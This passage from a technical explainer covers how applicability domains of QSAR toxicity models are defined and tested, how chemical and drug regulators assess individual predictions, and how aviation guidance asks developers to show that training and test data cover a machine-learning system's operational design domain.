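The developer has to choose a value for k, a distance measure and a cutoff. The cutoff can matter more than the method. Sahigara and colleagues tested four rules for setting it on 108 compounds from another source, all with five neighbours and straight-line distance. The most lenient rule, which set the cutoff at three times the average distance within the training data, excluded one compound, while the strictest excluded 31.

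A single cutoff also suits some regions better than others, because a gap that is normal in a sparse region may be suspicious in a crowded one. *Defining a novel k-nearest neighbours approach to assess the applicability domain* (Sahigara, Ballabio and colleagues, 2013) proposes giving each training compound its own threshold, based on how crowded its surroundings are.

The usual rule for fingerprints compares the new molecule's highest Tanimoto similarity to any training compound with a cutoff. *QSAR-Guided Virtual Screening and Molecular Dynamics Reveal Olaparib as a Repurposing Lead* sets the cutoff at 0.40, *Graph Neural Networks vs. Traditional QSAR* at 0.5 and *ProfhEX* at 0.7. A molecule whose closest match has a similarity of 0.56 would meet the first two cutoffs but not the third. The rule also gives every fragment equal weight, so two molecules can score highly because they share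 a long, inert chain, even if they differ in the one group that makes a chemical toxic.

Density methods use all the training compounds instead of only the closest few. Each compound adds an amount that shrinks with distance:

f(x) = Σ exp(−d(x, xᵢ)² / 2s²)

A chemical is outside the domain if its total falls below a cutoff, which developers often set so that only the lowest few per cent of training values fall below it. They also have to choose s, which sets how far each training compound's influence spreads. In the example with training compounds at 0.62 and 3.38, an s of 0.5 gives a total of 0.45 at the empty midpoint and 10.0 at either cluster, so the method detects the gap. An s of 2 gives 15.8 at the midpoint and 13.9 at either cluster, so the method wrongly rates the empty midpoint as the safest part of the range.

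### Disagreement within an ensemble

None of these measures uses the model's predictions. An ensemble does. The developer trains several models on the same task, varying the random starting point or the sample of data, and measures how much their predictions for a chemical differ:

σ(x) = √[ Σ (ŷₘ − ȳ)² / (M − 1) ]

M is the number of models, ŷₘ is the prediction of model m, and ȳ is the average prediction. *Do LLMs Know When They Are Wrong About Molecules?* (2026) uses the spread of predictions across the decision trees in a random forest, which is already an ensemble, and across five neural networks.

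Using an ensemble means choosing how many models to train, how different to make them and how much spread in their predictions to tolerate. Models that learn from the same data can share a mistake. If every model in the ensemble takes only log P as its input, they will all treat the organophosphate as an ordinary compound, and their predictions may agree closely.

A classifier usually provides a simpler signal, the probability it assigns to each class. A compound with a 95% probability of being toxic is a clearer case than one with 55%. QSAR-ME Profiler 2025 treats a linear classifier's prediction as outside the domain if the probability is between 25% and 75%.

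### Conformal prediction

The cutoffs for all these measures are rules of thumb, and none guarantees how often accepted predictions will be right. With conformal prediction, the developer instead starts by choosing an error rate. The developer then sets aside compounds with known values, called the calibration set, and uses the model's errors on them to put an interval around each new prediction.

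Jeliazkova, Kochev and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Heuristics*, set out the procedure in three steps. The developer calculates the size of the error, |y − ŷ|, for each of the n calibration compounds. If the aim is for a share 1 − α of intervals to contain the true value, the developer then sorts the errors and takes the one in position

⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. Calling this error q, the interval for a new chemical is ŷ ± q.

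With 99 calibration compounds and a target of 90%, q is the 90th smallest error. If the new chemical comes from the same pool as the 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it is no larger than q is at least 90%. This holds even if the errors don't follow a bell curve or the model is inaccurate.

The argument requires exchangeability, which means that any order of the 100 compounds is equally likely. Compounds drawn at random from one collection meet this requirement. If a company calibrates on its old products and then asks about a new family of molecules, the requirement is not met, and because the formula does not correct for this, far fewer than 90% of the intervals may contain the true value.

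The guarantee also holds only on average across queries. If 80% of queries are common solvents and 20% are pesticides, intervals that contain the true value for 98% of the solvents but only 58% of the pesticides would meet a 90% target exactly. Someone who works only with pesticides would be badly misled. For classifiers, developers can calibrate each class separately, but this still gives no guarantee for an individual molecule.

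A poor model's intervals meet the coverage guarantee by being wide. If q is 0.8 on a base-10 logarithmic scale and the prediction is 2.0, the interval runs from 1.2 to 2.8. Its ends differ by a factor of about 40, which may be too wide a range to support any decision.

Plain intervals have the same width for every chemical. To vary the width, the developer can divide each calibration error by an estimate of how hard the compound is to predict, σ̂(x), and use ŷ ± q × σ̂(x) as the interval. The estimate can be one of the older measures, such as distance to neighbours, leverage or an ensemble's spread. Jeliazkova and colleagues instead trained separate models to estimate difficulty, and applied the method to more than 100 existing models on VEGA, a QSAR platform. The intervals contained the true value as often as intended on VEGA's test sets, and their widths correlated strongly with the platform's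 own applicability index.

According to Jeliazkova and colleagues, wider intervals are a sign that exchangeability has failed. Plain intervals can't widen for the unfamiliar chemical, and adaptive ones widen only if σ̂(x) rises for it. If σ̂(x) were estimated from log P alone, it would not rise for the organophosphate.

For a classifier, the method returns a set of labels. A skin test with three possible results might give {weak sensitiser}, which is a clear answer, or {weak sensitiser, strong sensitiser}, which still rules out that the substance is harmless. A set with all three labels means the model can't distinguish between them, and an empty set means the compound is unlike anything in the calibration set.

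### Which measures find the bad predictions?

Klingspohn, Mathea and colleagues (2017), in *Efficiency of different measures for defining the applicability domain of classification models*, compared distance measures with measures of a classifier's confidence on ten datasets and six kinds of classifier. They ranked compounds from the most reliable prediction of one class to the most reliable prediction of the other, and scored each ranking by its AUC, the probability that a random member of one class ranks above a random member of the other. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

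One dataset had 6,512 compounds with results from the Ames test, which shows whether a chemical causes mutations in bacteria. For a random forest, the results were:

| How the predictions were ranked | AUC |
|---|---|
| At random within each predicted class | 0.80 |
| Best distance measure | 0.81 |
| Disagreement among the trees | 0.85 |
| The forest's own class probability | 0.87 |
| Best possible ranking of the same predictions | 0.96 |

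The distance measure was barely better than chance. No distance measure beat the classifier's own class probability on any of the ten datasets, although the differences were small when the task was very easy or very hard. On a liver toxicity dataset, where the forest did little better than guessing, no measure could pick out the good predictions.

Klingspohn and colleagues explain that a molecule far from the training data may still be easy to classify, because it may also be far from the boundary between the classes. A familiar molecule, however, can be right on that boundary. *A Systematic Survey and Benchmark of Deep Learning for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) likewise notes that distances measure how much the inputs have shifted, not how large the error is.

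This is a strong case for using class probabilities, but most of the datasets were split at random, so the test compounds tended to resemble the training compounds. Distance should matter more when the two sets differ. *BOOM* (2025) tested more than 150 combinations of models and tasks, and even the best model's average error was three times as high on out-of-distribution molecules as on in-distribution ones.

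Recent work also suggests that a model's confidence gets less trustworthy as molecules become less familiar. *ToxLens* (2026) reports tests on several kinds of toxicity, with the test molecules divided into quarters by their similarity to the training set. From the least similar quarter to the most similar, the average AUC rose from 0.77 to 0.86, and the calibration error, the typical gap between the probabilities a model gives and how often it is right, fell from 0.13 to 0.08. A check based on class probability alone would therefore be weakest on the least familiar molecules. *Accelerated Discovery of Materials with Extreme Work Functions through Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Fidelity Screening* (2026) found the same pattern in materials science, where candidates in sparse regions had larger errors and less reliable uncertainty estimates.

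The usefulness of distance also depends on the property being predicted. In *ToxLens*, the AUC for binding to the oestrogen receptor rose from 0.71 to 0.81, 0.95 and 0.96 as similarity increased. The AUC for the Ames test changed only modestly, which fits the earlier result of Klingspohn and colleagues. *ToxLens* warns against treating similarity as "a deterministic reliability rule for each molecule". *Physics-Based Molecular Fingerprints from Spectral Graph Theory* (2026) tests distances based on several kinds of fingerprint and calls their usefulness for this purpose "more modest" than for finding molecules with similar properties.

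After testing both kinds of check on the property in question, a developer can sensibly use distance to flag unfamiliar molecules and confidence to flag borderline ones.

### Admitting fewer queries

A stricter domain usually leaves a lower error among the predictions it admits, but it admits fewer of them. Sahigara and colleagues measured both effects for a model of bioconcentration, which is how strongly a chemical builds up in fish compared with the water around them. The table shows the results for the 108 compounds from another source. The typical errors are root-mean-square errors in powers of ten, calculated from the paper's published accuracy scores.

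| Rule | Share admitted | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.83 |
| Descriptor ranges | 98% | 0.76 |
| Distance from the centre, which ranks compounds as leverage does | 95% | 0.82 |
| Five nearest neighbours | 88% | 0.67 |
| Five nearest neighbours, stricter cutoff | 71% | 0.64 |
| Convex hull | 71% | 0.70 |
| Density | 57% | 0.64 |

Without a rule, the model was typically wrong by a factor of nearly seven. The stricter neighbour rule reduced this to about four. The density rule did no better, although it excluded 15 more compounds. The hull excluded as many compounds as the neighbour rule but did worse.

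Some exclusions were mistakes. Among the 95 compounds that resembled the training set, those outside the hull had slightly smaller errors than those inside. Distance from the centre was tested with two models on two test sets, and in three of the four comparisons the compounds it excluded were predicted better than those it kept. The samples are small, so one or two unusual chemicals could change the order of the methods. Descriptor ranges cut the typical error from 0.83 to 0.76 by removing only two of the 108 compounds.

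The Ames data show the trade-off on a larger scale. The random forest was wrong about one compound in five overall. Among the 30% of predictions with the highest class probabilities, the error rate stayed below 10%. It rose sharply in the least confident 10% to 20%, and rejecting the least confident fifth removed most of the regions where it exceeded 30%. When Klingspohn and colleagues ranked the same predictions by distance, the error rate hardly changed from the nearest compounds to the most distant, so rejecting distant compounds would have discarded answers with little reduction in the error rate.

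The right cutoff depends on what happens to a rejected query. A drug company searching a large library can discard many candidates. *Machine Learning for Toxicity Prediction Using Chemical Structures* cites a search in which removing the half of the molecules with the lowest applicability scores improved the results. A toxicologist with one chemical to assess can't switch to an easier one, and may have to run a slow and costly experiment if the query is rejected. Developers should therefore publish the error at several cutoffs, as well as a single inside-or-outside verdict. *QSAR Development for Plasma Protein Binding* compares domain methods by how much they improve performance and what share of chemicals they keep.

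### Activity cliffs

Every rule based on similarity assumes that similar molecules behave alike. An activity cliff is a pair of molecules in which a small difference in structure causes a large difference in effect. For example, levomethorphan, a powerful opioid, and dextromethorphan, a cough medicine ingredient, are mirror images. Standard ECFP4 fingerprints ignore handedness by default, so the two drugs have a Tanimoto similarity of exactly 1. If a model's training data included dextromethorphan, a similarity rule using these fingerprints would place levomethorphan well inside the model's domain.

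Ordinary tests can hide such failures. If both molecules in a pair are in the training data, the model can learn each one, and nobody tests whether it can predict the jump between them. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Molecular Similarity Works*, therefore split datasets so that pairs that differed greatly in some property had one molecule in the training data and the other outside it. They tested five models on three quantum-chemical properties of small molecules and found that errors were at least 15% higher in regions with steep cliffs than in smooth ones.

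More than 80% of the test molecules had a training neighbour with a Tanimoto similarity above 0.5, so a cutoff at that level would have admitted most of them. But the molecules in each "cliff" pair were less alike than the term suggests, with an average similarity of only about 0.04 in the mildest group and 0.11 in the most severe. The experiment shows that a close neighbour doesn't ensure an accurate prediction, but it provides less evidence about near-identical molecules.

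Hu and colleagues also trained models to give more weight to compounds near cliffs. For one property, how readily a compound dissolves in fat, this narrowed the gap in error between steep and smooth regions by up to 30%. A developer can also check whether a new chemical's nearest neighbours have similar measured values, and warn the user if they don't. Both methods need training data from both sides of the cliff. If the data include only the cough medicine, the opioid's fingerprint exactly matches that of a compound with a known, harmless value, and no calculation from those fingerprints can tell the two apart.

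## How chemical regulators decide whether to rely on a prediction

A company that wants to sell a chemical or a medicine may send the regulator a predicted toxicity instead of a test result. The model's applicability domain is some evidence of whether that prediction is reliable, but the developer chose how to calculate the domain and where to put the cutoff. Regulators therefore have their own rules for accepting predictions. Many of these rules build on principles agreed in 2004 by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 industrialised countries.

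### The five principles of 2004

Under these principles, a QSAR model proposed for regulatory use should come with:

1. a defined endpoint, which is the exact property it predicts
2. an unambiguous algorithm
3. a defined domain of applicability
4. suitable measures of how well it fits its training data, how stable it is and how well it predicts new chemicals
5. an explanation of the mechanism, if possible.

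Under the third principle, the developer should define the domain. The principle does not prescribe a method, set a minimum accuracy inside the domain, or specify what regulators should do with a chemical outside it.

Guidance from 2007 explains how to evaluate a model against each principle. It defines a model's domain as the range of structures and predicted values in which the model makes predictions "with a given reliability", and describes several valid ways to calculate it. The developer chooses that reliability, so a model that is right 95% of the time inside its domain and one that is right 70% of the time can both satisfy the domain principle.

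The principles do rule out some bad models. In *The New OECD (Q)SAR Assessment Framework*, Tcheremenskaia describes a model meant to predict long-term toxicity to fish. Its developers had ignored how long each experiment lasted, so some of the training data probably came from short-term tests. The model fails the principle on endpoints, so regulators can reject it without examining its predictions.

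### From judging models to judging predictions

Years of practice showed regulators that a valid model can still produce unacceptable predictions. The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) therefore adds four principles for the individual prediction:

1. The input is correct.
2. The substance is within the model's applicability domain.
3. The prediction is reliable.
4. The outcome is fit for the regulatory purpose.

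Assessors apply these principles using a checklist of 14 elements. They record whether the prediction fulfils each element, the element's weight and its uncertainty (low, medium or high). An element that the prediction fails, or that the company hasn't documented, counts as highly uncertain unless there is good justification. The OECD suggests accepting predictions whose overall uncertainty is low or medium, but each authority can set its own weights and requirements.

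The information comes from two standard forms. The model's developer describes the model in the QSAR Model Reporting Format (QMRF), which serves much the same purpose as a model card. The company using the model describes each prediction in the QSAR Prediction Reporting Format (QPRF), including how the substance relates to the model's domain. The second edition of the OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* adds another form for results that combine several predictions, such as a prediction for each ingredient of a mixture.

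The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), which co-led the project, has seen companies confuse the two kinds of assessment. Some expected every prediction from an acceptable model to be valid, according to ECHA's *OECD QSAR Assessment Framework in REACH dossier evaluation*, a set of answers from a March 2024 webinar. This confusion is one reason the agency does not share its assessments of models.

### One amine through the checklist

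Dibutylamine consists of two four-carbon chains joined by a nitrogen atom. Suppose a company wants to register it using a model's prediction instead of the standard fish test, which measures the concentration that kills half the fish (the LC50). Suppose also that the model has passed every check on the model itself.

*Assessment of (Q)SAR predictions and results* (Gissi, 2023) gives separate examples of how an assessor could rate different elements. The table applies four of these examples to this case.

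| Element | Low uncertainty | Medium uncertainty | High uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Structure and log P provided | Structure only | Only a registry number that does not clearly identify one structure |
| Domain | The model reports the substance as fully inside and explains why | It reports the substance as fully inside, but the calculation is unclear | It does not recognise some fragments |
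| Similar substances | Good predictions for similar amines with 6 to 10 carbons | Good predictions for similar amines with 3 to 6 carbons | Fair predictions for amines with 6 to 10 carbons, with one in the wrong class |
| Property | LC50 from the required test guideline | LC50 after 96 hours, species not specified | "Fish acute toxicity", with no details |

The company provides the structure and log P. Amines pick up a hydrogen ion in water, so the company also checks that it has entered the molecule in the form used in the training data. The model's output lists dibutylamine as fully inside its domain, with a clear explanation, and the model predicts the right kind of LC50. All three elements have low uncertainty.

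The company then compares the model's predictions for similar amines with measured values. The model is right about dipropylamine, with six carbons, but puts dipentylamine, with ten, in the wrong toxicity class. The assessor rates this element as highly uncertain. In Gissi's scheme, the overall rating depends on the most uncertain high-weight element, and ECHA gives every element high weight. The prediction is therefore unacceptable, although the model is valid and the substance is inside its domain. In practice, ECHA allows itself some flexibility to avoid rejecting predictions that are good enough.

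A prediction can also be too close to a legal threshold to be relied on. In an OECD example, the threshold is a water solubility of 0.10 mg/L, and the model's highly uncertain estimate is 0.09 mg/L. The estimate can't be used to tell which side of the threshold the true value is on, but it might be good enough if the threshold were 10 mg/L.

### REACH: a condition with some flexibility

REACH, the EU's main law on chemicals, requires companies to register the substances they make or import and provide information about their hazards. Some of this information normally comes from tests. Annex XI, reproduced in reachonline.eu's *Qualitative or Quantitative structure-activity relationship ((Q)SAR)*, allows a QSAR result to replace a test if the model is scientifically valid, the substance falls within the model's applicability domain, the result is adequate for classification or risk assessment,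 and the documentation is adequate and reliable.

ECHA applies the second condition less strictly than its wording, which would exclude every prediction outside the model's domain. It does not reject a prediction because one property of the substance is slightly outside the model's range, as long as the model predicts very similar chemicals in its training set well and the assessors find no other problems. If there are other problems, ECHA will probably include the substance being outside the domain among its reasons for rejection.

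The OECD framework is stricter about substances that are clearly outside the model's applicability domain or belong to a class the developer has excluded. Assessors should not consider the prediction further without a valid justification, such as that the test is technically impossible but the regulator still needs a number. Without one, the company has to meet the requirement another way, usually by testing.

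A company must also show why a substance is inside the model's domain. The Danish QSAR Database reports whether each substance is in the domain but not the reasons, so assessors can't check the result, and ECHA usually rejects the database's predictions. ECHA does consider predictions from a related Danish service that provides more detail. ECHA rejects claims that a substance is harmless if the only evidence is that the software found no structural warning signs, because the software may not cover the relevant fragment.

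ECHA applies the same tests to machine-learning models and had accepted some of their results by March 2024. It wants to be able to run the tool itself and get the same result the company did. It told companies not to submit answers from ChatGPT, which might output a made-up result and a different one the next day.

When a company submits a registration, ECHA checks that the file is complete, but as of 2024 this check did not cover the new fields on QSAR predictions. A prediction from outside the model's domain could therefore stay on file until ECHA evaluated the dossier.

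### ICH M7: two models and an expert

Medicines can contain traces of chemicals left over from manufacturing, and some of these may damage DNA and cause cancer. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) sets common standards for drug regulators and companies. Its M7 guideline allows companies to screen these impurities with QSAR models, which predict the result of the Ames test for mutations in bacteria.

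Under REACH, a single valid prediction may be enough, but M7 calls for two models of different kinds. A rule-based model looks for fragments that experts have linked to DNA damage, while a statistical model learns patterns from test results. If neither finds a warning sign, the company can put the impurity in class 5, which requires no special control for mutagenicity. An impurity with an unexplained warning sign goes in class 3, and the company must test it or keep it below a limit, usually 1.5 micrograms a day for a medicine that patients take for more than ten years.

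If one of the models reports that the impurity is out of domain, the company can't assign it to class 5 without further assessment. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH M7(R2) Questions and Answers* (2023) lists three kinds of expert review, which the company can use alone or together:

- compare the impurity with similar chemicals that have Ames results
- examine whether its structure could react with DNA
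- run another validated model of the same kind that has the impurity inside its domain.

If the review of an out-of-domain result finds no supporting evidence, the company can either run an Ames test or treat the impurity as mutagenic and limit it accordingly (Amberg, Andaya and colleagues, 2018, *Principles and procedures for handling out-of-domain and indeterminate results*).

Amberg and colleagues describe cases with opposite outcomes. Two impurities contained phosphorus in an arrangement that the statistical model did not cover, and the rule-based model flagged nothing of concern. The reviewers put both impurities in class 5 because two structurally similar chemicals, triphenylphosphine and its oxide, had tested negative. Another impurity was also outside the domain of a statistical model. A second statistical model gave an inconclusive result but highlighted an oxime group. The reviewers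 put this impurity in class 3 because the most similar chemicals with that group were mutagenic.

The regulator can check this reasoning. At the FDA, the reviewer of a drug application can send doubtful cases to an internal team, which may rerun the models, though the reviewer does not. In 2016 this team received 217 requests about M7 submissions, covering 473 chemicals.

### How often predictions fall outside

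In new drugs approved in 2016 and 2017, 18% of the impurities had an out-of-domain result. Companies resolved 70% of these cases with expert knowledge and 6% with another model. They tested or controlled the impurity in 21% of cases and did nothing further in 3%.

Amberg and colleagues also compiled predictions and Ames results for 15,886 chemicals from companies' private collections. About 25% were outside the domain of at least one model. Most models are trained on public data, which often lacks the fragments found in companies' unpublished compounds.

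| Statistical model | Rule-based model | Chemicals | Share that were mutagenic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 1,253 | 60% |
| Negative | Negative | 7,978 | 8% |
| Out of domain | Positive | 296 | 36% |
| Out of domain | Indeterminate | 78 | 28% |
| Out of domain | Negative | 2,027 | 12% |
| Out of domain | Out of domain | 1,558 | 12% |

The European Medicines Agency document argues that a mutagenic structure is unlikely to be out of domain, because chemists understand well which structures react with DNA. These figures offer only limited support for this, since they imply that about 20% of the mutagens had an out-of-domain result, compared with 26% of the other chemicals. Among the chemicals that were out of domain for both models, about one in eight was mutagenic.

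The statistical model's own probability, which some software calculates even for a chemical outside the domain, was more informative. When this probability was below 0.2 and the rule-based model was negative, 9% of the chemicals were mutagenic, close to the 8% for two clear negatives. When it was between 0.2 and 0.4, 17% were mutagenic. However, the companies pooled their results without revealing structures, so nobody could check for duplicates. The companies may also have been more likely to test impurities that already looked suspicious.

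*Guidance on the use of (Q)SAR models to predict genotoxicity* (2026), from the UK's Committee on Mutagenicity, cites research by Jayasekara and colleagues in which expert review overturned 75% of out-of-domain results. This suggests that experts can usually reach a conclusion, but it doesn't show how often they are right.

There is less evidence on how often predictions fail under REACH. In its webinar answers, ECHA explains why it rejects predictions but doesn't say how often. Three campaign groups, HEAL, EEB and CHEM Trust (2025), blame many non-compliant registrations on "adaptations", the law's term for permitted departures from the standard tests. Adaptations include QSAR predictions and other methods, such as inferring a chemical's properties from those of similar chemicals, so the complaint doesn't show how much of the problem comes from models.

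### Does "inside" have a common meaning?

A result of "inside the domain" may mean quite different things for two models. According to *Computational Approaches to Chemical Hazard Assessment*, the meaning of "domain" changes somewhat with the chemicals, the data and the modelling technique. In the bioconcentration example, different domain rules for the same model admitted between 57% and 98% of the same 108 compounds. The OECD notes that a narrower domain generally improves a model's measured performance, so a developer can get a better score by narrowing the domain.

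When an impurity falls outside a model's domain, a company can try another model, whose domain may include it. The company can also add the drug itself, or a few related compounds with Ames results, to the first model's training data. Amberg and colleagues report that this is often enough to bring an impurity inside the domain without substantially changing the model. The added results are evidence about similar chemicals, but the impurity's new in-domain status may depend on only one or two of those results.

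ECHA largely concedes the point. It has no plans to harmonise the definitions, because experts have failed for years to agree on the best one, and the OECD group included only regulators, though it would also have needed developers to agree. The agency accepts whatever definition the developer provides and separately checks what matters under any definition, such as whether the model predicts similar chemicals well. In the dibutylamine example, this check revealed a problem that was not apparent from the domain.

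This approach works well when similar chemicals have reliable test data and the assessor can run the model. ECHA's assessors ignore the Tanimoto score and judge similarity by what matters for the property in question, so they may spot a small structural difference that has a large effect. But the framework sets no numerical thresholds, so two competent assessors could disagree about the same prediction.

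The assessment is weaker for a new kind of chemical because there may be no test data on similar substances. The assessor then marks that element "not applicable" and has to rely more on the model's domain and on knowledge of the mechanism. The assessment is weaker still when an authority screens thousands of chemicals to decide which to investigate first. Nobody can review each prediction, so the OECD allows assessors to rely on the model checklist alone. A chemical that a model wrongly classifies as harmless and inside its domain may never reach an expert.

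## Showing that aviation data cover the declared envelope

Unlike a toxicologist, a pilot who is about to land can't stop to examine a doubtful prediction from a camera system that locates the runway several times a second. Aviation regulators therefore expect evidence about the system before the aircraft flies, including data from the whole of the declared envelope.

For conventional aircraft software, engineers specify what each function must do and check the code against that specification. A trained model learns from examples, so its operational design domain (ODD) also has to determine which data the developer collects. If the ODD for a runway camera includes landings towards a low sun, the training images must include them too.

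### From operations to data requirements

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) explained how to show that data cover the declared envelope in Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. The paper deals with models that assist people or work alongside them, and that stop learning before approval. The table applies its steps to a hypothetical runway camera.

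| Step | What the developer defines | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concept of operations | Who uses the system, for which tasks and in which scenarios | A pilot uses the camera to line up with the runway |
| Operational domain | The operating conditions for the whole system | Daytime landings on paved runways in visibility of at least 1 km |
| ODD of the machine-learning part | More detailed conditions, including properties of the sensors | Visibility of at least 2 km, with limits on image brightness and blur |
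| Data requirements | The origin, accuracy, labelling and spread of the data | Labelled images for every range of distance and brightness |

In this scheme, the designer declares the operational domain. It is closer to the ODD of a whole car than to the car's target operational domain, which is the set of conditions the car will actually meet.

The machine-learning part may have a narrower ODD than the system around it. In the example, the camera's model needs 2 km of visibility, although the aircraft may land in 1 km. EASA allows developers to narrow the ODD to the conditions in which the model performs well enough. As with the applicability domain of a toxicity model, narrowing the ODD improves the measured performance. But the aircraft will still fly in the excluded conditions, so another part of the system has to handle them.

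The developer then divides the data into three sets, one for training the model, one for choosing between versions of it and one for the final test. EASA says that for safety-related applications the test set should share no data points with the other two. Taken literally, this would let a developer train on one frame of a landing video and test on the next, which is almost identical. Reserving all the images from some airports for the test would be much stricter.

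The data must also be complete, with examples from every part of the ODD, and representative, with those examples in the proportions found in operation. If half of all landings take place under cloud but only 1% of the images show cloud, the data may be complete without being representative.

EASA wants the test data to cover the whole ODD "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness", and wants developers to evaluate the model's performance across all pairs of ODD parameters. It doesn't give a number for either. On completeness, it cites MLEAP, a European research project, which concluded that developers must assess each case separately, usually with a lot of expert judgement.

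### Guidance, proposed rules and an unfinished standard

EASA wrote the concept paper to show applicants what it is likely to require. The paper is not law, though EASA may refer to it in individual certification projects. At first, EASA will accept machine-learning parts only below the two highest assurance levels for airborne equipment.

EASA published its first proposed AI regulations in November 2025, and public comments closed in March 2026. In September 2026 the agency still had to respond to them, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. The proposal contains general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and EASA plans a second proposal to apply them to individual areas of aviation. In June 2026 EASA also released a new version of the concept paper, which adds more autonomous systems and models that learn by trial and error.

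SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE have been writing a joint standard for certifying aircraft products that contain AI. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) present *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* as one of its foundations. In 2024 EASA still listed the standard as work in progress, even though the agency expects developers to define their ODD parameters according to industry standards.

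### Kinds of data at the edge of the envelope

Kaakai and colleagues sort data by where they lie relative to the ODD. Their example is an aircraft's flight envelope, but the table uses the runway camera, with an ODD that covers distances of 500 to 5,000 m from the runway and visibility of 2 to 10 km. The distance to the runway must also be no greater than the visibility.

| Category | Meaning | Example |
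|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Well inside the ODD | 2,000 m away, in 8 km visibility |
| Edge case | Exactly one parameter at its limit | 5,000 m away, in 8 km visibility |
| Feasible corner case | Parameters at their limits together, inside the ODD | 500 m away, in 2 km visibility |
| Infeasible corner case | Parameters at their limits together, outside the ODD | 5,000 m away, in 2 km visibility |
| Outlier | Outside the ODD | 7,000 m away, in 9 km visibility |
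| Inlier | Wrong data that appear to be inside the ODD | Taken from 3,000 feet away but recorded as 3,000 m |
| Novelty | Inside the ODD as written, but outside it if the author had included a missing parameter | 2,000 m away, in 8 km visibility, with snow covering the runway |

A simple range check can find the outlier, but the inlier and the novelty pass it and make the data look more complete than they are. The mislabelled photograph counts as an image taken from 3,000 m away, although the real distance was 914 m. The snowy runway counts as an ordinary image because the ODD has no entry for snow.

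A missing parameter can also make an ODD too strict. The camera might work well from 7,000 m if the runway lights are on. An ODD that ignores the lights would exclude that image as an outlier, although one that accounted for them would include it.

Whether a case is a corner case or an outlier depends on which part of the system is being considered. In the flight-envelope example, a component for take-off must work from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it, at speeds up to 0.4 times the speed of sound. There are too few data from below sea level to train a model, so the designers limit the model to altitudes at or above sea level. A take-off at the top speed and 1,300 feet below sea level is a corner case for the component but an outlier for the model inside it. The component has to recognise such a case and handle it without the model.

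In the same example, the ODD mistakenly sets a speed limit that heavy cargo aircraft often exceed during take-off, which would be discovered only in operation. Unless the designers meant to exclude these aircraft, the ODD needs a higher limit and the developer needs more data.

### How many samples would be enough?

Suppose the camera's ODD has ten attributes, such as distance, visibility and the height of the sun, and the developer divides each into five ranges, or bins. The number of combinations is

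5¹⁰ = 9,765,625

Pairs are far fewer. There are 45 ways to choose two attributes from ten, and each choice has 25 combinations of bins:

45 × 25 = 1,125

Each image has a value for all ten attributes, so it covers 45 pairs at once. The developer needs at least 25 images to cover every pair, and in practice a few dozen well-chosen ones would be enough.

Testing every pair of conditions can still miss a failure that needs three. The camera may work with any two of a wet runway, a low sun and a long viewing distance, but fail when all three occur together. Ten attributes with five bins each give 15,000 combinations of three conditions. A set of 40 images contains at most 4,800 of them, less than a third.

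One image per combination would also say little about how often the model fails there. If the failure rate is p, the chance that the model passes n independent trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

To show that the failure rate is below 1%, the developer therefore needs about 300 trials without a failure. For every combination, that comes to

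300 × 9,765,625 ≈ 2.9 billion samples

As few as 7,500 images could be enough to cover every pair, because each image counts towards 45 pairs. But each pair includes 390,625 combinations of the other eight attributes. The camera could fail every time in one of these combinations and still have a failure rate far below 1% for the pair.

Even 2.9 billion samples would leave some doubt. The 95% confidence level applies to each combination separately, so if the true failure rate were 1% everywhere, about 480,000 combinations would still pass all 300 trials by chance. A single failure in 300 raises the upper bound to about 1.6%, so the developer would need more trials. A 1% failure rate is also high for many aircraft functions. Showing a rate below one in a million in every combination would take about 29 trillion samples.

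The trials must also be independent. A camera that records 30 images a second would produce 2.9 billion in about three years, but it would record 1,800 of them during a one-minute approach to a single runway. If the camera confuses that runway with a nearby road, it will probably do so in many of the 1,800 images, so they provide much less evidence than images from 1,800 separate landings.

EASA also wants developers to calculate how much worse a model could do in operation than in development. One mathematical bound on this gap is

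gap < √{[d × log(2N/d) + log(1/δ)] / N}

Here N is the number of training examples, d measures how flexible the type of model is, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. The bound avoids counting combinations, but it is usually too loose. If d is one million and δ is 5%, 10 million training examples guarantee only that the two error rates are within 55 percentage points of each other. With a billion examples, they could still differ by 9 points. EASA accepts that such bounds often need an unreasonable amount of data for large neural networks, and suggests using a large separate test set instead. Both methods give an average over the conditions in the data, which can hide a combination in which the model always fails.

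### Reducing the number of combinations

Researchers at the German Aerospace Center have tried to make the check manageable by removing combinations that can't matter. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, applied this to VerticalCAS, an experimental neural network that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. It has five inputs:

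| Input | Range | Bins at first | Bins kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in altitude | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 32 |
| Other aircraft's vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 1 |
| Time until the aircraft are closest | 0 to 60 s | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advice | Nine kinds | 9 | 1 |

The full grid has 55,296,000 combinations. The researchers reduced this to 192,000 by assuming that the other aircraft flies level and by leaving the previous advice out of the analysis.

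They then applied some physics. Two aircraft far apart in altitude can't collide if they have only a few seconds to close the gap. With τ seconds left, the largest difference in altitude that still matters is

100 ft + (3,200/60) × τ

up to the limit of 1,500 ft. The 100 ft is the vertical separation that counts as a near miss. With ten seconds left, this gives 633 ft, so the developer can leave out every combination with a larger difference. The researchers also removed encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically. This left 76,416 combinations.

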